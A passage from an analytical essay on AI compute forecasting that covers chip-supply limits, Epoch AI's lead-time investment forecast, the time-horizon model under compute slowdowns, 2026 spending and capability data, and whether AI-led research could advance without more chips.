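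The bound therefore does not change the estimates for 2030. It matters for the highest requirements in Cotra's model, such as 10³⁷ FLOP for a brain-sized network with a long horizon or 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution. Developers could meet those by 2034 only if better algorithms reduced them first. Negele and colleagues conclude that the bound makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely.

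A shortage of skilled labour could still slow the industry well before it reaches such a bound. McKinsey's *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* projects that the US could be short of 59,000 to 146,000 chip engineers and technicians by 2029. This is weaker evidence about AI chips, because TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan.

### The share that leading developers hold

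Total chip production limits milestones that need AI to run almost everywhere. A single large training run depends equally on total production and the developer's share of it, since doubling either has the same effect. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. OpenAI's share was near the bottom of the 10% to 40% range that Epoch AI assumed in 2024 for one developer.

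OpenAI and Anthropic have a growing share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its compute grew about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to have about 10 gigawatts each by the end of 2027, more than the 6 that Epoch AI thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would require in 2030.

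A developer cannot outgrow the industry for long. Suppose the two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and keep quadrupling theirs each year while the total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

20% × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41% after two and a half years, and 20% × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84% after five.

Growth in AI chip production would have to slow towards that of the chip industry long before AI chips made up all of the industry's output, unless the industry itself grew faster. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth from that point would require the world to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

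## The forecast that longer lead times will slow investment

Factories can keep increasing chip output only while someone keeps paying for it. In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that developers' stocks of compute would soon grow more slowly, because investors would have to wait longer to see whether each round of spending had paid off. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had $1 trillion worth of compute around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expected this to take until around 2035. They thought AI progress would slow as well, because developers would have less compute for experiments.

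### Investing one step at a time

The second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A system a thousand times larger would cost at least $10 trillion, and nobody knows whether the resulting AI would earn that back. When Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand compute in smaller steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, putting each new model on sale and checking the returns before paying for the next expansion.

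An invented example shows why this is sensible. Suppose a giant project costs 1,000 and has a 25% chance of earning 3,000 and a 75% chance of earning nothing. Paying for it all at once loses 250 on average. If a trial costing 10 would reveal whether the project will succeed, the investor can run it first and continue only if the result is good. That gains 490 on average, but the investor has to wait for the trial to finish.

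That wait gets longer as projects grow, because larger projects need things that take longer to build. Edelman and Ho measure lead time from planning an AI project to deploying the model:

| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
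| Build a very large data centre or a power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

These figures come from past projects and suppliers' delivery times. Meta waited six months for 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Large American power stations have taken two to six years to build. ASML delivers chipmaking tools 12 to 18 months after the order, and a factory then needs more time to install them and reduce the number of defective chips. TSMC's factory in Arizona was expected to take about three years to build, not counting permits.

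The lead time grows from almost nothing at $30 million to between four and five years at $300 billion. That range spans four tenfold increases, so Edelman and Ho estimate that each one adds about a year. The growth is uneven, however, because going from upgrading a factory to building a new one adds two to three years on its own.

The last two rows also depend on how much the rest of the industry spends. Chip factories serve the whole industry, so the industry may need new ones long before any single developer has spent $300 billion.

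### Why the delay is five years and not two

OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when Edelman and Ho wrote, and they estimated that the stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, growing 67-fold from $15 billion to $1 trillion would take 5.3 years, until about the start of 2031, which is close to their "around 2030".

A 67-fold increase is 1.8 tenfold increases. If each of those adds a year to the lead time, the simplest calculation has the trillionth dollar of compute arriving 1.8 years late, near the end of 2032. Edelman and Ho instead give a date near 2035. They explain that the delays accumulate but don't state the rule they used.

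Under one rule that comes close, each 2.2-fold step takes a year plus the extra lead time for the stock at the start of that step. The extra lead time in years is log₁₀(stock ÷ $15 billion), which is zero at $15 billion and one year at $150 billion.

| Stock at start of step | Length of step (years) | Total time at end of step (years) |
|---|---|---|
| $15 billion | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $33 billion | 1.3 | 2.3 |
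| $73 billion | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| $160 billion | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| $351 billion | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| $773 billion (part of a step, to $1 trillion) | 0.9 | 9.3 |

Adding 9.3 years to September 2025 gives the start of 2035. Other rules could give a similar date, so this match doesn't prove that Edelman and Ho used this one.

The two calculations differ in how they model investors' behaviour. If companies keep placing orders on the old schedule, a longer lead time delays each delivery once, and the total delay is about two years. If companies wait for each order to produce results before placing the next, every delay also postpones all the later orders, and the total delay grows to four years. More than half of the four-year delay therefore depends on investors waiting for results.

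The delay also depends on how much lead time each tenfold increase adds. Edelman and Ho first say "around a year" but later treat eight months as their estimate and four months as plausible. Under the rule above, eight months would delay the trillion-dollar date by 2.7 years, and four months would delay it by 1.3 years.

The starting figure of $15 billion looks low. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, including buildings and power equipment as well as chips. At that price, OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion. If the rule starts from $72 billion at the end of 2025, with a first step of one year, it reaches $1 trillion in late 2030. If it starts from half as much, it reaches $1 trillion in mid-2032. An error in the starting figure can therefore move the date as much as the lead times do.

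The forecast also covers a developer's total compute, and training runs can grow faster than the total for a while. Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by taking compute from other uses.

### Models in which money follows expected returns

Edelman and Ho describe investors who act on results they have already seen. In Epoch AI's economic model *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner knows in advance what AI will be worth, and divides the world's output between consumption, computing hardware, research and other investment to make people's consumption over time as valuable as possible. More compute automates more tasks, which raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more compute.

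This planner has no reason to wait, so it spends long before AI earns much. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about a quarter of the world's output. Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so automating all their work even slightly sooner is worth an enormous sum.

*GATE* does limit how fast compute can grow, but it does so through prices. If g is the compute added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock, then

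cost relative to the normal price = ((1 + a × g)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × g),

where a and χ determine how steeply the cost rises. The model uses values of χ above 2, partly because chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. Setting a = 1 and χ = 3 for illustration, a planner who doubles the stock in a year pays 2.3 times the normal price for the new compute. Quadrupling the stock costs 7 times the normal price, and multiplying it by ten costs 37 times. The planner can always pay more to go faster. A real company that needs a new chip factory next month can't buy one at any price.

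Potlogea and Ho changed the model's assumptions to try to bring its $25 trillion investment figure closer to reality. Assuming that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research barely changed the figure. Adding a 50% chance that AI could never automate more than 30% of tasks lowered it to about 15% of world output, still far above actual spending. They say they don't know the main reason for the gap. They also consider the model's forecast of 23% economic growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and Epoch AI recommends using the model to study how these forces interact, not for precise predictions. Edelman and Ho call the $25 trillion figure dubious, and their argument that investors will wait is one possible explanation for why nobody is spending that much.

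Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, takes a middle position. In this extension of Cotra's model, investors "wake up" once AI can readily automate 6% of the mental work in the economy. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap, and world spending on chips doubles every three years or so. To estimate how fast world spending would grow, Davidson used the chip industry's recent revenue growth, the time it takes to build a factory and the growth of weapons production in wartime.

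In Davidson's model, automation speeds up economic growth and research on chips and algorithms. With his best-guess inputs, getting from AI that can automate 20% of mental work to AI that can automate all of it takes about 12 years through rising human investment alone, but about five years when the effects of automation are included. The model leaves out delays in putting a finished AI to work, which are part of the wait that Edelman and Ho emphasise.

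Davidson's growth rate for spending now looks low. Epoch AI finds that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year, or doubling every 16 months. Some of that money pays for buildings and for equipment unrelated to AI.

### Chip supply depends on AI progress

Better AI attracts investment, which pays for more chips, and the chips help developers make better AI. Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, add a second loop, in which AI speeds up hardware research and so makes compute cheaper. The supply of chips therefore depends partly on AI progress, although many forecasts treat it as unaffected by that progress.

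Feedback between AI revenue and chip orders enlarges any surprise. Suppose a late factory leaves chip supply 10% below expectations. The resulting weaker models bring in less revenue, so chip buyers cut later orders by another 5%, which leads to a further cut of 2.5%. If the cuts keep halving, the total shortfall approaches 20%, twice the original. An unexpectedly good model increases revenue and orders through the same loop. Long lead times slow each round, so much of the effect may arrive after the forecast's deadline.

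This makes the identity P(M) = Σ P(M given H) × P(H) harder to use, though it still holds. A forecaster can't estimate the probabilities for chip supply before considering the milestone, because the supply in 2030 depends on how good AI is in 2028. A forecaster can also easily count the same news twice. If chip orders rise because a new model is selling well, the orders are not separate evidence that AI is improving. They matter only for the further progress the extra chips will allow.

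### What had happened by late 2026

Edelman and Ho listed several reasons why they might be wrong. Investors might not need to wait for deployment if they could use better benchmarks, or measured relations between compute and economic productivity, to estimate what a larger model would earn. Lead times might also shrink. The first phase of Colossus took 122 days to build, whereas a typical project of that size takes one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, a government could pay for a crash programme, and robots might eventually speed up construction. They still didn't expect these factors to prevent a slowdown.

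**Investors have waited less than the forecast assumes.** In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind these plans, and lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped. Investors provided about $15 billion for five data centres before construction began.

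The other $34.5 billion buys more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Lenders are releasing it in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as equipment is delivered. They can seize that equipment if Anthropic stops paying. The schedule only resembles stepwise investment, because the releases don't depend on new evidence that AI is profitable.

Uncertainty affected the terms of the loan but did not delay it. Broadcom, a supplier that benefits from the deal, agreed to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that portion pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are repaid last.

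Investors also got evidence about returns sooner than the lead times suggest. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Investors could see this growth within five months because the revenue came from models running on chips that were already installed. By September the company had signed $517 billion of compute deals, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*.

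The evidence on construction times is mixed. Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt-scale data centres can take two years or less, at or below the low end of Edelman and Ho's range. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch AI tracks. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But SemiAnalysis found that one site planned for Oracle has slipped to 2029 because it has no gas pipeline.

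Growth in compute has not slowed at the leading developers. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. Both rates are well above the forecast's 2.2-fold.

Edelman and Ho predicted a gradual slowdown, so this is weaker evidence against them than it seems. Under the rule reconstructed above, growth stays at 2.2-fold a year until September 2026 and then falls to about 1.8-fold, which makes 2027 the real test. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for that year. If that means 12, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year since the end of 2025. That is somewhat slower than its earlier threefold growth, but nowhere near the predicted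 slowdown.

The computing power of newly sold AI chips worldwide grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Limited supply seems to have held companies back more than doubts about returns have. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still lack the compute to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) relays an estimate that the amount of text the world's chips can generate is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. If growth slows under these conditions, long lead times at chip factories may well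 be the cause, but it won't be because investors are waiting for proof of returns.

That could change as companies become unable to fund expansion from current income. In June, Epoch AI projected that, from the third quarter of 2026, five of the largest technology companies would together spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in. They would then need to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in that quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Lenders have more reason to insist on seeing results before they lend when a borrower can't cover the cost from its own income.

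## The time-horizon forecast under slower growth in compute

AI milestones should arrive later if companies slow their spending on compute, which they had not done by late 2026. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay with a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Under OpenAI's spending plans of September 2025, AI that can complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast assumes that AI-led research on algorithms will not keep speeding up progress without more chips (a "software-only singularity").

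### What a time horizon measures

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people first attempt most of them, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that shows how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because the model succeeds more often on shorter tasks.

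For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives OpenAI's GPT-5, a model from August 2025, a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, and GPT-5 usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person. The people who set the times were new to each task, so an employee who already knew the project would often need less time. A one-month horizon therefore means tasks that would take a skilled newcomer a month, or about 167 working hours.

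From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Compute grew steadily over the same period. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's research compute since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about which chips the company used and how fully it used them. On a logarithmic chart, OpenAI's compute and the horizons of its models both follow nearly straight lines with nearly the same slope.

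### From compute growth to horizon growth

The derivation is easiest to follow with growth counted in doublings per year. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.7 doublings a year. Compute that grows fourfold a year grows by two doublings, so halving its growth rate means it doubles once a year.

Let Y be the horizon, C the training compute and A the multiplier for better algorithms, so that A × C is effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues first assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute. If the relation is a power law, multiplying effective compute by ten always lengthens the horizon by the same factor, and

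growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

They estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

They next assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that compute limits how many experiments researchers can run. With E for experimental compute,

growth of A = constant × E^λ ÷ A^β.

Here λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up research, and β measures how much harder each further improvement is to find. If E grows steadily, the growth of A settles at the rate where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. That happens when

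growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E.

At recent rates of compute growth, algorithmic progress gets halfway to this steady rate within months.

The last assumption is that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, so both grow as fast as the total. Then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute.

If γ, λ and β are constant, horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ ÷ β. With compute growing by 2 doublings a year, the formula gives 0.454 × 1.95 × 2 = 1.77 doublings of the horizon a year, or one every 6.8 months, close to the measured seven months. For the forecast, they divided the past growth of OpenAI's horizons by the past growth of its compute and applied that ratio to future compute, so they didn't need these separate estimates.

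Assuming that training and experiments take constant shares of research compute has little effect on the forecast. If final training runs take a tenth of research compute, and training compute grows fivefold a year while experimental compute grows fourfold, the time horizon grows only about 7% faster than total research compute would imply.

### The test on two families of models

If the relation is a power law, models that share the same algorithms should fall on a straight line on a plot of log horizon against log training compute, and the slope should be the same for every set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though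 less carefully than METR usually does.

This produced 30 data points. After allowing each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The trend levelled off for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error with an ideal balance of model size and data. This raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

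They don't consider the test decisive. It covers only two families, some levelling off remains, and other theories also predict a straight line.

A curve that levels off fits the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, though an extra parameter usually improves the fit. Under that curve, slower compute growth delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues therefore treat their main estimates as a lower bound on the delays if returns to compute are diminishing. But the longer delay depends on a few of the biggest models in two families. The curve is also hard to reconcile with the steady trends they started from, because it implies that steady compute growth should have produced slowing growth in horizons.

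A tenfold increase in time horizon may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The Llama and Qwen models date from 2024, when even the best models had horizons of less than an hour on the seven-month trend. A slope measured on them may be too steep for longer tasks, which would also make the delays longer.

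### How much later the milestones arrive

Six doublings would raise GPT-5's time horizon from 2 hours 17 minutes to 146 hours, a little short of a working month. They would take 42 months at seven months each, ending in early 2029. If compute growth had halved in August 2025, each doubling would take 14 months, and all six would take 84 months, ending in August 2032.

Whitfill and colleagues used a more gradual slowdown. They took OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that spending then keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that the compute a dollar buys keeps growing as it did from 2018 to 2025. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

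| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need come after the slowdown. A working month is about four times as long as a working week, so a one-month time horizon takes two more doublings to reach than a one-week horizon, which adds two years to the delay. Each doubling after the slowdown must therefore take about a year longer, or roughly 19 months instead of seven.

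At that rate, the three extra years for 80% success correspond to three doublings, so the 50% horizon would be about eight times the 80% horizon. The ratio varies by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, almost eleven times its 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

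### Inputs that rose together

The historical record cannot show that compute caused the growth in horizons, because everything else that might have caused it grew steadily too. OpenAI's staff, for example, grew about 1.6-fold a year. If compute grew fourfold a year and the horizon 3.3-fold, models in which the horizon depends on compute, on staff or simply on the date would fit those years equally well. They would differ only in their forecasts. If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year while staff numbers keep rising at the old rate, the horizon would double every 14 months under the compute model, but still every seven months under the other two.

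The test on Llama and Qwen partly avoids this problem because it varies compute while holding algorithms fixed. It supports the direct effect of training compute, measured by γ, but not the assumption that algorithms improve more slowly when compute for experiments grows more slowly. About half of the predicted slowdown comes from that assumption.

| If compute growth halves and... | Months per doubling | Months for six doublings |
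|---|---|---|
| compute never mattered | 7 | 42 |
| algorithms keep improving at the old rate | 9.5 | 57 |
| algorithms depend on experiments and human staff | 13 | 76 |
| algorithms depend on experiments alone | 14 | 84 |

The second row uses γ = 0.454 and training compute that had been growing fourfold a year. With those values, the horizon's old growth of 1.71 doublings a year required 3.8 doublings of effective compute, 2 from training compute and 1.8 from algorithms. If training compute grows by one doubling a year instead of two, effective compute grows by 2.8 doublings a year, or 74% of the old rate.

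This calculation also implies that algorithms have been improving about 3.5-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues get the same figure from METR's data and note that it matches an earlier estimate that used a different method. The agreement is encouraging, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

The third row comes from an appendix that adds human researchers to the model. The growth of A becomes

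(λ ÷ β) × (0.33 × growth of E + 0.67 × growth of staff).

When staff get two-thirds of the weight, halving compute growth slows growth in the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model. The effect remains large because staff numbers grew much more slowly than compute, and so contributed little to past progress, and because training compute still affects the horizon directly. If the same shortage of money slows both hiring and chip purchases, the slowdown is the full 50%.

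The appendix counts only human staff. If AI agents also count as researchers, the same formula implies that the total research workforce would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to make up for halved compute growth. Whether labour can replace compute at all is disputed.

OpenAI's published figures give another reason to doubt the estimate of γ. They measure how well its base models predict text, which reflects pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored about as well as GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training, including the shift to models that reason before answering. The Llama and Qwen comparison mainly varies pretraining compute, so it may reveal little about how compute in the later stages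 affects horizons. However, OpenAI's measure uses a small sample of text, and pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

### Faster horizons without faster compute

A better test of the model came when horizons began to grow faster. METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019 but 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. METR's latest measurements appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They show a doubling every 3.6 months, according to a report by The Information relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

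If horizon growth were proportional to compute growth, this speed-up would require compute to grow about 15-fold a year. OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing only three- to fourfold a year, so something else must have changed.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the speedup. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's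 use of AI in its own research.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence for it from the public report. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speed-up. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures of AI ability, but these mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. METR's tasks are of the same kind, so progress may have sped up less on other work.

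The speed-up shows that compute growth alone does not determine how fast horizons grow. Compute may still matter as much as Whitfill and colleagues think, because AI assistants may have raised the progress that researchers get from each doubling of compute. In that case, halving compute growth now would lengthen the horizon's doubling time from 3.6 months to 7.2, roughly the pace of 2019 to 2025.

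### The forecast against the horizons and plans of 2026

Time horizons are already well ahead of the forecast. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that the old trend implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and guessed 24 hours to allow for a faster recent trend. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in May, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The seven-month doubling trend from GPT-5 put that level around the start of 2028, and the slowdown in compute growth would have delayed it by another two years.

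This head start changes the dates more than a slowdown would. A one-month horizon is about two doublings beyond a one-week horizon, so starting from November 2026 gives these dates:

| Months per doubling | One-month horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|
| 3.6 (latest trend) | Mid-2027 |
| 7 (old trend) | Early 2028 |
| 14 (compute growth halved) | Spring 2029 |
| 19 (rate implied after the slowdown) | Early 2030 |

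Even the slowest case is about three years earlier than the 2033 forecast.

The starting level of one week is uncertain. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it has since added longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast date by about four months on the latest trend and by almost two years if each doubling takes 19 months.

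Horizons are also much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring. OpenAI's agents still fail at over half of the two-to-four-hour tasks taken from its everyday research, which suggests a 50% horizon of at most about three hours. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models. Going from three hours to a working week takes almost four doublings. That would take just over a year on the latest trend but about six years if each doubling took 19 months, so a slowdown could still greatly delay the automation of whole jobs.

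OpenAI's spending plans have changed repeatedly since the forecast. The Information's headline on the September 2025 plan referred to a "$350 billion computing cost problem." Later in 2025 Sam Altman spoke of committing $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of computing resources, but by February 2026 the company was aiming for about $600 billion through 2030, according to iTnews' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around US$600 billion through 2030*. Mint's *OpenAI's Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reports a later increase to about $750 billion, reflecting new agreements with cloud providers. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports a figure of $856 billion from a July presentation to a business partner. That figure covers infrastructure as well as computing power, so part of the increase may come from a broader definition.

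These rough estimates assume that the totals cover 2026 to 2030, that spending starts at $50 billion and grows at a constant rate, and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. Under the $600 billion plan, spending grows by 45% a year and OpenAI's compute doubles annually, half its earlier growth rate. Under the $856 billion plan, spending grows by 65% a year and compute grows 2.3-fold a year. By the original rule of proportionality, the horizon doubles about every 14 months with the smaller budget and every 12 with the larger, so six doublings take about a year less with the larger budget. However, both totals include inference, and the rule applies only to research compute. If OpenAI spends a growing share on serving customers, its horizons will grow more slowly than these figures suggest.

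## Whether AI research can advance without more chips

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the pace of research on algorithms depends on compute alone, so in their forecast slower growth in compute always delays AI. But AI systems might be able to keep finding better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Effective compute would then keep growing even after the supply of new chips stopped, and AI could still reach a milestone despite the shortage. The better AI systems are at this, the less a chip shortage would lower the milestone's probability.

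Whether AI-led research could set off a software-only singularity, in which progress accelerates on the same chips, depends largely on how well extra thinking can replace experiments there isn't enough computing power to run. Careful reasoning can rule out some bad ideas without a test, but researchers usually have to train a model to learn whether a promising idea works.

### The elasticity of substitution

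Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let E be experimental compute, L research labour (human or AI) and F the research effort they produce together. If σ is constant, then

F = (γ × E^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1 or more, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, the amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort.

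To find the ceiling, set today's compute and labour both to 1, give them equal weights, and let labour grow without limit while compute stays at 1. With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to zero and

F = 0.5^(1/ρ) = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

An elasticity of 0.5 makes the exponent 1, so research can never go more than twice as fast as today. An elasticity of 0.83 (five-sixths) makes the exponent 5, and the ceiling is 32 times today's speed. The same formula gives the speed for smaller increases in labour:

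| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |

The speeds differ by less than a factor of two with ten times the labour, but range from 2 to infinity with unlimited labour, so a forecaster can't learn much about the ceiling from the effect of a modest increase in labour. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, the ceilings of 2 and 32 fall to 1.5 and 7.6. Unlimited labour is also unrealistic with a fixed stock of chips, because AI systems doing the research need chips to run on.

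How much this matters for a milestone depends on the deadline. Suppose a milestone needs a hundredfold gain in effective compute, all of it from algorithms that would otherwise improve threefold a year. Reaching it would take 4.2 years at today's speed, 2.1 years at twice that speed and about seven weeks at 32 times that speed. If AI researchers became abundant tomorrow, the milestone could be reached within three years even at the lowest elasticity in the table, but at that elasticity it could not be reached within one year.

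### When progress feeds on itself

These times are too short if ideas get harder to find. With research effort F in place of experimental compute, the time-horizon model's equation for algorithmic efficiency, A, becomes

growth of A = constant × F^λ ÷ A^β.

Now suppose that AI can do everything a human researcher does. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when this loop makes progress accelerate without limit:

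| Elasticity | Condition for a software-only singularity |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ ÷ β is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ ÷ β is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve |

They consider the last condition implausible, because human researchers working alone could then have set off the same explosion.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate λ ÷ β by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of OpenAI's research inputs since late 2022:

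1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.95.

Here the annual growth rates are 1.1 for algorithmic efficiency (tripling every year), 1.3 for compute and 0.85 for staff. The weight of 0.67 is compute's estimated share of research spending. At an elasticity of exactly 1, only the remaining third of spending counts, which lowers 0.95 to 0.32, far below the threshold.

The result is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Tenfold growth raises λ ÷ β to 2.0, which is enough for a singularity if the elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the relevant figure is still 0.67, which is too low.

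### What AI companies' purchases imply

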